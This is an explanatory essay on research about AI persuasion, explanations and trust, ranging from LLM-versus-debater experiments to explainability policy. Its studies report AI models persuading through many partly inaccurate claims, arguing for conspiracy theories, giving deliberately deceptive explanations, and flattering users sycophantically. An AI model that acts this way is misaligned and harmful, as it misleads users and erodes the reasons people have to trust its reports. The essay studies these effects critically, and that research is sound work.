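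Good arguments can also persuade people who distrust the source. In four experiments published in 2019, Emmanuel Trouche, Jing Shao and Mercier gave people sound arguments for the correct answers to logical puzzles. Trust in the source sometimes affected whether people accepted the answer, but apparently because they gave a distrusted source's argument less thought, not because they held it to a different standard once they considered it. However, people can check every step of an argument about a logical puzzle, which patients can't do with most of a surgeon's reasons.

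Mercier and the two-route theorists differ partly in emphasis, since both accept that people use sources and arguments. When people aren't thinking hard, two-route theorists expect them to follow an attractive cue, while Mercier expects them mostly to keep the opinion they already have. The finding that people usually move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's estimate fits Mercier's view better.

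### Persuasion by conversational AI

Researchers can run much larger tests with large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because they can instruct a model to use a particular style and have it talk to thousands of people. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, in which models tried to persuade participants of a position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

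Each model received one of eight written prompts. The basic prompt, which was only to be as persuasive as possible, moved people by about 8 points. Compared with the basic prompt, a prompt to provide facts and evidence moved people 2.29 points more, and the next best prompt moved them 1.37 points more. Two approaches meant to build a connection with the listener did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, in which the model tied its case to the person's values, and deep canvassing, in which it drew out the person's views before arguing. Tailoring the conversation to the person's background and opinions added less than half a point on average.

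The prompts that produced more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and those claims were often wrong. Fact-checking software rated 81% of the claims across all the experiments as accurate. But when one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. Using a second model to pick the most persuasive of several replies also reduced accuracy, by about 2 points in the models that benefited most.

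Being false does not seem to have made claims more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up facts, it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real ones. This is a weak test, since the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A simpler explanation is that a model that has to produce a lot of evidence runs out of good evidence.

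### Elite debaters against a faster opponent

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with skilled people in 18,978 text conversations. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a person or a machine. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. They chose the issues they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The AI models still changed opinions by 4.6 points more than they did.

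After this, 43 of the debaters came back for about eight hours of coaching. They practised against the AI and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. It still beat them by 4.1 points. But it typically wrote a 294-word reply in less than a second, while debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of less than 2 points.

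People also thought less of the slower, briefer AI. On scales from 0 to 100, they rated its arguments and how much they had learned about 11.8 points lower each. They rated its understanding of them 6.8 points lower and their enjoyment of the conversation 6.4 points lower, although they rated the AI 7.5 points more human. Ratings of arguments and learning fell the most, which suggests that the AI's advantage came mainly from what it told people. But the restriction also made the AI less pleasant to talk to, and people who find a conversation convincing may rate it higher on everything.

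The unrestricted AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation and the restricted one about 12. Average persuasiveness closely tracked the number of claims in both human and AI conversations. After adjusting for that number, the researchers found no clear difference between human and AI persuaders. They note that more claims may persuade because each adds something, because one of them is more likely to appeal to the listener, or because a long list makes a case look strong. Petty and colleagues raised the last possibility about Chaiken's six arguments.

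The results on accuracy make it hard to dismiss the possibility that people were merely counting claims. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's suspicion that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of false claims (a correlation of .05). But these results do not prove that people were counting, because someone who thinks carefully about a statistic she cannot check will give a false one as much weight as a true one. To distinguish counting from careful thought, an experimenter would have to keep the number of claims constant and vary how well they support the conclusion, as the Missouri experiment did.

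The low correlation is also a problem for Sperber and Mercier's view, at least on subjects where people can't easily check a claim against what they know. A long list of facts used to be reasonable evidence that a speaker knew the subject, because someone who knew little would soon run out. The list stops being evidence if a system that is often wrong can produce one as easily as a system that is usually right.

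Most of the change in opinion did not last. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. On the two-route theories, an effect that came only from cues should fade quickly, and both effects did largely fade. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. That counts against the idea that its long, rapid messages worked by leaving people no time to think.

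In a separate experiment, AI raised more money for charity than professional fundraisers. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked to the AI gave 14.7 pence more on average. They also rated it more informative and empathetic than the fundraisers, so it is unclear from this result which quality mattered. All these conversations were written exchanges between strangers, and a doctor whom a patient has known for years may be harder to outdo.

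### Conspiracy beliefs and trust in the persuader

In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI* (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. An AI model then answered their points over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Removing the facts from such a conversation would be a stronger test of whether they persuade people.

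Later experiments by the team and others tested what had made the conversations persuasive. The model was about as persuasive when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. But when the researchers told it to persuade people without facts or evidence, the effect largely disappeared. Politeness and attention were evidently not enough to change an existing belief. The experiment can't show that people weighed the facts well, because removing the facts also removed any impression of knowledge they gave.

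In 2026, Costello and colleagues recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and had the AI argue for it or against it. The AI increased belief about as effectively as it reduced it. Telling it to use only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracy theories. This instruction could work even if participants became no better at spotting falsehoods, because a speaker limited to true statements has less to offer in support of a false conclusion.

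This study also measured trust, which most persuasion experiments do not. People liked the AI that argued for the conspiracy theory more than the one that argued against it, and talking to it raised their trust in AI more.

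## Explanations and human-like manner in AI systems

Most software that gives advice recommends a diagnosis, a price or a loan decision, and its developers choose what to show with the recommendation. They can add an explanation, or give the software a name or a friendly or confident tone. Researchers have tested all of these, but they have measured trust more often than whether people follow good advice and reject bad advice.

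### How closely explanations and trust go together

Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI*, pooled 90 studies from a search covering 2017 to 2024. They found a correlation of .196 (95% confidence interval .174 to .218) between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Explainability therefore accounts for about 4% of the variance in trust. If both follow a bell curve, then in a random pair of users, the one with the more explainable system will be the more trusting one about 56% of the time.

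The results behind this average varied widely between studies, and about 78% of that variation was beyond what chance would produce. Based on the spread that Atf and Lewis report, the true correlation in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about .01 to .38. Explanations may therefore matter a fair amount for some systems and hardly at all for others.

A correlation also does not show which factor causes the other. Users who already trust a system may rate it as easier to understand. Atf and Lewis give a single figure for all 90 studies, without separating experiments that added explanations from surveys that asked about them. It is also unclear what data they pooled. They excluded qualitative studies that reported no statistics, but report that 30 of the 90 measured trust through interviews and observation, which don't usually yield a correlation.

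The other 60 studies used questionnaires, which record what people say about a system but not whether it deserved their trust. Atf and Lewis quote the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues, who note that understanding a system can also make people distrust it. Explanations that worked perfectly would raise trust in good systems and lower it in bad ones, so the average correlation could be close to zero. The size of the correlation therefore does not show whether explanations work.

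### Empty explanations from software

*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) adapted the photocopier experiment to a phone app that recommended meals for losing weight. Thirty people, all with a background in IT, used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother who disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, for example that the app used the mother's age, weight and height to calculate her calorie needs. The other ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

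| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Chose the salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The difference between 2 and 9 is unlikely to be due to chance, even in groups this small, but the difference between 0 and 4 could be. One of the empty explanations also included a claim about the salad, though the reason given was circular. It promised the best result from the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". All four people who chose the salad after an empty explanation said they wanted the best possible result for the mother, so they may have been responding to that promise.

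In a 2019 study by Vivian Lai and Chenhao Tan, software predicted whether hotel reviews were fake and highlighted the words that supposedly revealed the fakes. People followed the predictions slightly more often when the software highlighted words, even if it chose them at random.

In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people checked eight claims from fact-checking websites with help from a language model that was wrong about half of them. One group read why the model had reached its verdict, and another read why it was more or less certain. The third read a sentence that only repeated the verdict and certainty score already on the screen. The three groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how often they used its verdicts.

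People rated the repeated verdict less helpful (3.3 out of 5) than the two real explanations (3.8 and 3.9). Unlike the users of the meal app, they could also read the documents behind the model's verdict, and many may have judged the claims from those. Empty explanations may work best on people who have no other information and little reason to care. The empty reason at the photocopier seemed to work under the same conditions.

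### Explanations and the evidence behind them

Warren and colleagues' participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions and the explanation in 52%. Reading an explanation partly replaced reading the documents, since 83% of participants who saw only the repeated verdict opened every document, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups that saw real explanations.

This did no measurable harm. People who read the reasons for the verdict used 76% of the correct verdicts and 39% of the incorrect ones, compared with 73% and 36% for people who saw the verdict repeated. But the researchers had made the documents unusually easy to reach, with a single click on the same page. In earlier experiments that linked to outside sources, only 10% to 28% of people followed the links.

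Participants who trusted the system more reported using the evidence less, with a correlation of −.29. Trust may have made checking seem unnecessary, or people who checked may have found mistakes and trusted the system less as a result. One participant wrote that they had checked the system's claims because they did not trust it, which fits the first explanation, but the study did not vary trust, so it cannot show which came first.

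### Telling right advice from wrong

A 2022 review by Max Schemmer and colleagues pooled experiments on whether explanations from AI systems improve people's decisions. People decided better with an AI that gave explanations with its predictions than with no AI, but no better than with an AI that gave only predictions.

More recent experiments separate cases where the advice was right from cases where it was wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying or assessing used cars judged whether the asking prices of 16 cars were reasonable. An AI system analysed each car's photographs and specifications and gave advice that was right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also saw explanations in ordinary language.

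People followed correct advice 74.6% of the time with explanations and 69.9% without them. They rejected wrong advice 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations raised their overall accuracy from roughly 62% to 65%, mainly because people agreed more often with a system that was usually right. Someone who followed every recommendation without looking at the cars would have scored 75%.

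Mishra and colleagues suggest that the explanations failed to help people catch errors because they described the system's reasoning without adding evidence about the car. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* had similarly found that seeing how a simple model priced a flat made people less likely to notice when the model had made a large mistake, perhaps because they had too much information to attend to.

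Explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check. In a 2023 study by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues, software suggested the exit from a maze and highlighted a route as its explanation. When the maze was hard, following the highlighted route was much quicker than solving the maze, and people accepted fewer wrong answers than without an explanation. Sunnie Kim and colleagues reported in 2025 that explanations from a language model made people rely more on its answers, whether right or wrong. However, people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which a reader can spot without knowing the subject.

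The effect can also depend on when people see the advice. Spillner and colleagues had 298 people predict whether university students would graduate or drop out. Software made recommendations for 15 students and was wrong about four of them. Overall, explanations made no significant difference to stated trust or to how often people accepted wrong advice. But people who saw explanations reported more trust than those who didn't if they had to make their own prediction first (3.34 compared with 3.20 out of 5), and less if they saw the recommendation straight away (3.09 compared with 3.25).

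People who have already studied a case may use an explanation to confirm what they think. In this study, people who committed to an answer before seeing the recommendation accepted wrong advice more often than people who saw it straight away, contrary to earlier research by Zana Buçinca and colleagues. The explanations followed simple rules and could not have revealed any systematic fault in the software, so the study was not a good test of whether explanations help people find such faults.

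None of these experiments found a large change in trust. Some researchers do find that trust rises, especially when they measure it just after making something easier to understand. In *Can AI Help Explain AI*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) used a language model to write plain-language descriptions of the technical charts that data scientists use to show which factors influenced a prediction. The descriptions raised the trust of 128 participants by 0.26 points on a five-point scale, and their sense of understanding by 0.35 points. The gain was largest for people who had seen the fewest such charts. The experiment did not test whether participants actually understood, so a fluent but inaccurate description might have raised both scores as much.

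### Persuasive reasons for bad advice

Language models can give a reason for almost any recommendation, and that reason does not have to describe how the model reached it. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, September 2026) reports on an experiment in which such reasons led people to reject promising ideas. The original paper is *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025). The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for inventions with a social purpose, and had 72 experts and 156 non-experts screen 48 entries to a competition on health equity.

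According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, some reviewers worked without AI, some saw GPT-4's recommendations to pass or reject each entry, and some also saw the model's reasons. The recommendations alone improved reviewers' decisions. Adding reasons made reviewers follow the recommendations more often but did not improve their decisions, because reviewers became particularly likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. In a passage that Wright quotes, the researchers blame explanations for "substituting persuasive text for independent verification".

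An earlier abstract of the paper is more favourable to explanations. Lane and colleagues tracked reviewers' mouse movements and found that those who looked more closely at the model's grounds for rejecting an entry on objective criteria overruled it more often, particularly if they had seen reasons. Both findings could be correct if reviewers who look closely find the mistakes in an explanation, while others read it and stop checking. But reviewers chose how closely to look, so the careful ones may have been better reviewers to begin with. The study also used the panel's opinion to measure how good a decision was, and nobody yet knows which inventions will work.

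The model in *The Narrative AI Advantage* was sometimes mistaken, whereas Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) deliberately produced misleading explanations for *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing*. In their study, 1,192 Americans rated how likely 20 headlines or trivia statements were to be true. After each rating, an AI system classed the statement as true or false, with or without an explanation, and participants could change their ratings. Wrong verdicts changed people's beliefs more when they came with an explanation, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones.

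Neither a habit of careful thinking nor a low opinion of AI reliably protected people. But they found explanations less credible when the stated reason did not support the verdict. This is some evidence for Sperber and Mercier's view that people evaluate arguments. However, a false reason can still support a verdict, and readers need to know the facts to recognize that it is false.

The paper also mislabels at least one of its examples. It labels the statement that a plane's black box is black as true, and an explanation that the box is bright orange to make it easier to find after a crash as deceptive. Flight recorders are orange. If this is more than a slip in an illustration, some of the "deceptive" explanations may have persuaded people because they were correct.

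### Choosing not to see an explanation

These experiments showed people explanations whether or not they wanted them. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, Chan (2026) let participants choose whether to see them. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real loan of $10,000. An AI system had rated one borrower as low risk and the other as high risk. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings, but only about 45% chose to see the explanations when they had the option.

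Participants who would earn a bonus if the loan was repaid were more likely than others to look at the ratings and more likely to avoid the explanations, especially when they knew the explanations might involve race and gender. In a version that drew attention to fairness, they skipped the explanations about 10 percentage points more often than participants whose pay did not depend on repayment. The difference almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones.

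Chan interprets this as wilful ignorance. People who saw that the system had penalised women or borrowers who were not white were more likely to overrule it, even though its recommendation was the profitable one. A loan officer who doesn't look can take the profit without considering whether the rating was fair. The explanations were informative enough to change decisions, which is a better sign of their quality than a rise in trust, but this also gave some people a reason to avoid them.

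People also undervalue explanations when they have nothing to hide. In a second experiment, participants saw a loan that the AI had rated as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. They said how much they would pay to learn whether this gap was the reason for the rating. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent those years studying for a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because if the gap was the reason, the rating was probably wrong. But the amount they were willing to pay fell by 25.6%. It rose, by 23.7%, only when Chan took them through the logic.

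The patient who reacted badly to an anaesthetic in childhood could make the same mistake and not think to ask her surgeon for an explanation.

### Agreement as a cue

Mishra and colleagues varied both a cue and explanations, so their experiment allows a direct comparison of the two. Half of the participants saw only the AI's overall assessment of each car. The others also saw its separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, which sometimes agreed and sometimes conflicted. The researchers chose the cars so that the overall assessment was right 75% of the time in both cases, so agreement was no guide to whether participants should follow the AI.

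| Change in percentage points | Right advice followed | Wrong advice rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Adding explanations | +4.7 | −2.3 |
| Showing the two assessments | +4.9 | −6.1 |
| Showing them when they agreed | +9.2 | −12.5 |
| Showing them when they conflicted | +0.6 | +0.5 |

Adding explanations and showing the assessments each led people to follow right advice more often, by almost the same amount. Only the assessments made people reject wrong advice less often by a statistically significant amount (−6.1, compared with −2.3 for explanations), but the difference between the two figures is small enough that explanations may have done similar harm.

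The assessments had an effect only for cars on which they agreed. Both came from the same language model, so the second was a little like Goldman's disciple, who repeats whatever the first expert believes, but participants seem to have treated it as an independent opinion. When the assessments conflicted, participants behaved as if they hadn't seen the conflict, rather than taking it as a reason to look harder at the car.

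### Names, voices and warmth

In a 2014 study by Adam Waytz, Joy Heafner and Nicholas Epley, 100 people used a driving simulator. Some rode in a car that drove itself, and others rode in the same car with a human voice and the name Iris. People trusted Iris more and blamed it less for a crash that another driver had caused. The car drove the same way in both versions, so the extra trust didn't come from better driving. The experiment can't show whether the name or the voice made the difference, because Iris always had both.

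Michelle Cohn and colleagues tested two such features separately in a 2024 study of 2,165 Americans using a simulated chatbot. People who both read and heard the chatbot's answers rated the information as more accurate than people who only read the same answers. The chatbot called itself either "I" or "the system", and "I" raised accuracy ratings in only one of the settings tested. Neither study tested whether people became worse at noticing false information.

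Training a language model to sound warmer can make its answers less accurate. In a 2025 study, Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher trained five language models to give warmer and more empathetic answers, then tested them on questions about facts, medicine and conspiracy theories. The warm versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. They also agreed more often with users' false beliefs, particularly when the user's message expressed sadness. Models trained to be colder did not deteriorate in this way, so retraining alone does not explain the errors.

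If Ibrahim and colleagues' result holds for the chatbots people use, a chatbot's warmth could be a slight sign that it is less accurate. But they compared versions of the same model, so a warm model from one company may still be more accurate than a cold one from another. They also measured the models' errors but not users' reactions, so their study does not show how many people would have believed the wrong answers.

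The models that Ibrahim and colleagues made friendlier scored about as well as the originals on standard tests of ability, which don't measure how a model responds to sad users with mistaken beliefs. A company that relied on such tests could make its chatbot friendlier without noticing that it had become less reliable.

### Flattery and shared values

Sycophancy means agreeing with a user to please them. Myra Cheng and colleagues reported in 2025 that 11 leading language models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did. In two experiments with 1,604 participants, including one where people discussed a real conflict from their own lives, those who received sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers higher, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again.

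Flattery increased trust in advice that gave people a more one-sided view of their own behaviour. Users would struggle to correct that view from experience, because someone who never apologises doesn't learn how the other person would have responded. Companies also have little reason to reduce the flattery if they judge their models by how much users like the answers.

A friendly tone does not seem to cause this effect. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told the Associated Press that making the delivery more neutral while keeping the content the same made no difference. The effect depended on the content of the AI's comments about people's actions. Flattering answers also contain reasons, such as why the user's friend was being unfair, so the result does not simply show that manner matters more than content. The reasons persuaded people, but the model had selected them to suit the user.

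A chatbot's tone can affect how people react when it agrees with them. In a 2025 experiment with 224 people, Yuan Sun and Ting Wang varied how friendly a chatbot was and whether it changed its answers to match the user's opinions. Changing its answers made a less friendly chatbot seem more genuine and increased trust, but it made a friendly chatbot seem less genuine and reduced trust. People may accept either friendliness or agreement but become suspicious when they get both.

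People don't always want an adviser to agree with their conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) measured the values of 121 people, such as whether they cared more about achievement or about the people close to them. Each participant then read eight dilemmas, with advice from three chatbots. One dilemma was whether to take a promotion or spend more time with one's children. For a parent who put family first, one chatbot recommended more time with the children because being there is how a parent cares for them. The second gave the same advice, but because turning down the promotion would leave the parent free for a bigger offer later. The third recommended the promotion because the money would help the parent care for the children.

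Participants most often preferred to ask the chatbot that shared their values but recommended the opposite decision. They chose it 40% of the time, about 10 percentage points more often than the one that shared only their decision, and 8 points more often than the one that shared both. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their own view from an adviser with the same values. Reasons make this possible because, unlike a bare recommendation, they show what an adviser is aiming at, which is part of what Mayer and colleagues mean by integrity.

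The preference weakened when participants imagined giving the chatbots new tasks, and they moved toward the one that shared both their values and their decision. They also became more reluctant to use any chatbot, choosing none 12% of the time when they only had to consult one and 38% of the time when it would act on their behalf. A person can ignore a chatbot that reasons well but reaches the wrong conclusion if it only gives advice.

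### Confidence, length and statistics

In 2024, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from an AI system. When the system's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people were less confident in the system and agreed with it less often. They also answered more questions correctly, because they accepted fewer wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect, which may have been due to chance. This is one of the few studies of a cue that measured trust, reliance and accuracy together.

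In a 2025 study, Mark Steyvers and colleagues asked people to judge how likely it was that a language model had answered questions correctly. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but the extra length did not make the answers more accurate or help people tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their judgments improved when the researchers changed the wording of the explanations to match the model's confidence, as measured by the probabilities it assigned to its answers.

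These two studies suggest that expressed confidence is more useful for helping people decide which answers to check than for reassuring them. For this to work, a model has to hedge more often when it is likely to be wrong, because users can't sort its answers by confidence if it sounds equally sure of all of them.

Statistics can also work as a cue. Warren and colleagues had removed source names from their documents, and participants complained and tried to guess the sources. Some found documents with numbers more credible. One said they usually sided with the AI if the evidence had figures "from respectable sources", although the screen didn't show where the figures came from.

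### Explaining the oversight instead of the mechanism

Passengers board planes without knowing how jet engines work or who is flying. Kroeger, Slocombe and colleagues (2022) argue in *Social Explainability of AI* that passengers do this because they trust the regulators and authorities behind the airline, and that AI systems could earn trust in the same way. A social explanation describes the arrangements around a system, such as who has certified it and how it protects users' data, rather than how the system reached its output.

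Kroeger and colleagues compared social explanations, technical explanations and combinations of the two. The effects on trust depended on people's knowledge of digital technology. More technical information increased trust among those who knew more. People who knew less trusted the system most when they received social explanations and least when they received only a technical explanation. Across all participants, combining the two built more trust than social explanations alone.

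This may be one reason the studies that Atf and Lewis pooled disagree so much. A technical explanation could raise trust among engineers but lower it among other people, who may feel that they can't understand the system. This difference may also help explain the results of the meal app, whose users all had a background in IT.

For someone who can't understand how a system works, a social explanation offers some of the evidence that Goldman recommends, such as appraisals by other experts. A certificate helps people tell good systems from bad only if the certifier tests systems and rejects the bad ones. If every company can buy one, it is no better than the empty explanations in the meal app. Kroeger and colleagues measured trust, and their participants had no way to find out whether a certificate meant anything.

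People also consider motives. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a tool that estimated their carbon footprint from travel. The residents appreciated a detailed account of how the tool calculated its figures, but the account did little to change how they felt about using the tool. They trusted it largely because researchers had built it, rather than a company hoping to profit from it. Hardin would have thought it sensible to consider motives, though well-meaning researchers can still make mistakes in their calculations.

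## Whether AI systems should have to be explainable before they are trusted

The residents of Vienna trusted a carbon calculator because of who had built it, but many people would want more than that from a system that helps decide who gets a loan or bail. In 2018, a British House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on someone's life should be in use unless it could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" for its decisions. The committee accepted that its rule might delay the use of deep neural networks, which learn from data how to make decisions and do so many small calculations that nobody can follow why they gave one answer rather than another. *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (Zerilli, Knott and colleagues, 2018) quotes the committee as an example of a demand that goes too far.

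The usual argument for such a rule goes like this:

1. People should rely on an AI system in serious matters only if they have good grounds to trust it.
2. Only explanations of its decisions give them such grounds.
3. Faithful and understandable explanations are available.
4. People who receive these explanations will trust more wisely.
5. So people should rely on an AI system in serious matters only if someone can explain its decisions to them.

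A faithful explanation reports the process that actually produced the decision. The first two premises are enough to establish the conclusion, and the other two determine what the rule would achieve. If faithful explanations are unavailable, the rule amounts to a ban on opaque systems in serious matters. If they are available but don't help people to trust wisely, the rule costs money and does little good.

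### Who needs grounds, and for what

Whether the first premise is plausible depends on what trust is. On Baier's or Hawley's account, nobody has grounds to trust a machine, because it has no goodwill and makes no commitments. The premise would then rule out every AI system, however well its makers explained it. The premise is more plausible if it means that people need good grounds to expect the system to do its job.

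Whether to trust an AI system also depends on the alternative. A doctor alone on a night shift may have doubts about a program that reads scans, and still be right to use it if she would otherwise have to guess. She needs reason to think that she will do better with the program than without it. The patient may not need that reason herself, because she relies on the hospital to have checked the program, as it checks its scanners.

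Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, distinguishes having good reason to believe what a system reports from being justified in using it to make decisions. A bank may have excellent evidence that its software predicts who will repay, and still do wrong by using it if the people it turns down have no way to object. The argument above concerns the evidence, and trust may be irrelevant to the separate question of whether people can object.

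### Testing instead of explaining

The philosopher Alex John London disputed the second premise in 2019, arguing that careful testing gives people good grounds to rely on a system they can't explain. He contrasts doctors with structural engineers, who understand the forces on a bridge well enough to explain why it will stand. Doctors often lack that kind of knowledge. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and they still aren't sure how lithium steadies people's moods. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine, similarly says in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021) that most of the 4,900 drugs doctors routinely prescribe work in ways that nobody fully understands, and that doctors use them because trials have shown that they help.

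London adds that a convincing explanation can do harm. Surgeons used to treat breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this made the cancer less likely to return. A series of clinical trials later showed that the theory was wrong. In his view, a hospital that prefers a less accurate system because it is easier to explain will miss diseases that the better system would have caught.

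The comparison with drugs is weak in one respect, because software that did well on last year's scans may do badly when the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating a different group of patients. A pill stays the same from one year to the next, and human bodies hardly change. London accepts this, and wants developers to test systems on data from varied settings, find out where their accuracy drops, and keep checking after hospitals start to use them. He would also limit each system to the tasks on which it has passed such tests.

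Testing in this sense involves more than counting right answers. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma, who defend a similar view, call an algorithm reliable only if it also fits what experts know about the subject. On their view, a program that predicts criminality from photographs of faces would be unreliable even if it scored well on test pictures, because experts know that the shape of a face doesn't show whether someone is a criminal.

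One of London's examples shows both the strength and the limits of his position. Researchers trained a neural network to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than other patients because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, which made them more likely to survive. Many people take this as proof that doctors must be able to see how a system works. London replies that the network was right about who would die under normal care, and that the mistake would be to use it for a different task, deciding who could safely go home.

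He is right about where the mistake lies, but how people would find it also matters. A test on past records would show that the network was accurate, because those records came from hospitals that gave patients with asthma extra care. A trial that used the network to decide admissions would reveal the problem, but some patients might die. A doctor who could see that the network treated asthma as a sign of lower risk would quickly spot the mistake. An explanation is valuable because it can show that a system will fail in conditions that nobody has tested yet.

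An explanation can put people off a system that works. Shah describes a model that predicted which hospital patients were about to die, partly from whether a priest had visited them. Doctors who want to know why a patient is dying may find this ridiculous and stop using the model. But if its purpose is to tell staff when to call the family, it doesn't matter that the visits don't cause the deaths. Shah thinks the staff only need to know that the model was right nine of the last ten times.

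### An accurate system in a careless process

Buijsman argues that even if results are all that matter, they depend on more than the system's accuracy. In serious matters a person usually makes the final decision, so much depends on what that person does with the system's advice.

In a 2023 study by Max Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with advice from software that was 86% accurate. When the software disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Other people rely on AI too much. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job applicants with the help of AI. Recruiters whose system was 85% accurate did worse than those whose system was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort, spending less time on each applicant and clicking on less of the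 material.

People seem to make little use of a system's stated accuracy when deciding whether to trust it, though it may be good evidence. In a 2019 experiment by Ming Yin and colleagues, participants who were told that a model was right 95% of the time agreed with it in 81% of cases, while those who were told it was right only 60% of the time agreed with it in 75%.

These studies show that accurate software is not enough, but they don't show that explanations would provide what is missing. Buijsman admits that most of the explanations researchers have tested made little or no difference to people's decisions. He suspects they failed because they didn't give people a real understanding of the system. Participants who saw them were no better at predicting how the system would judge new cases. If he is right, the case for explanations depends partly on explanations that nobody has yet produced.

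A hospital could also address the problem by testing doctors and software together. London asks for trials that measure whether patients do better when doctors use the system, and such a trial would reveal whether doctors had stopped paying attention. Buijsman concedes that if people get better results in practice with an opaque system, nobody can object to it on the grounds of results. His studies are therefore a good reply to anyone who judges a system by its accuracy alone, but a weaker reply to London.

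Unexplained answers are more troubling if the system later gets worse. In a 2024 study by Nicolas Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with help from a chatbot. Some saw only its answers, while others also saw explanations. Those who saw only answers relied on the chatbot more, and kept relying on it just as much after it began making more mistakes. A trial that ended before the chatbot got worse would have missed this continued reliance.

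The second premise is false as stated, because tests can give good reason to rely on a system that nobody can explain. But tests only show how a system behaves in the tested conditions, and an explanation may reveal a fault before it hurts anyone.

### Whether machines face a double standard

Zerilli and colleagues reject the second premise for a different reason. They argue that demanding more of a machine than of a judge is a double standard, because people can't see into a judge's mind either, yet they think they can have good grounds to trust her.

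Plenty of evidence shows that human decisions are opaque. Legal researchers have found that publicity about a case affects judges about as much as it affects jurors, even though judges do their best to ignore it. A judge who has already settled on what seems a fair result may then search for a precedent to support it. Appeal courts seldom overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, because the trial judge saw the witness and they did not. The record doesn't capture what the trial judge saw, which is a serious omission because people can tell so little from a face.

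Zerilli and colleagues support a right to an explanation of AI decisions, but think it should be the kind that people give one another. A judge may tell an offender how much weight she gave to his criminal record and how much to his remorse. She doesn't describe what went on in her brain, and she probably couldn't say why remorse got the weight it did. A car insurer could similarly tell a customer that her age and experience counted in her favour, that her many trips at night counted against her, and that she would have paid the lowest price if she had done no more than 10% of her driving at night. On this view, how much a decision-maker has to disclose should depend on what is at stake, whether the decision-maker is a person or a machine.

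In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers a critic of opaque AI who complained that nobody can guarantee that a program for sorting scientific data uses only relevant features. Peters argues that nobody can guarantee this about a human scientist either, because irrelevant features can influence her without her knowledge. If it can still be rational to trust her classifications, the lack of a guarantee can't be what makes it irrational to trust the program.

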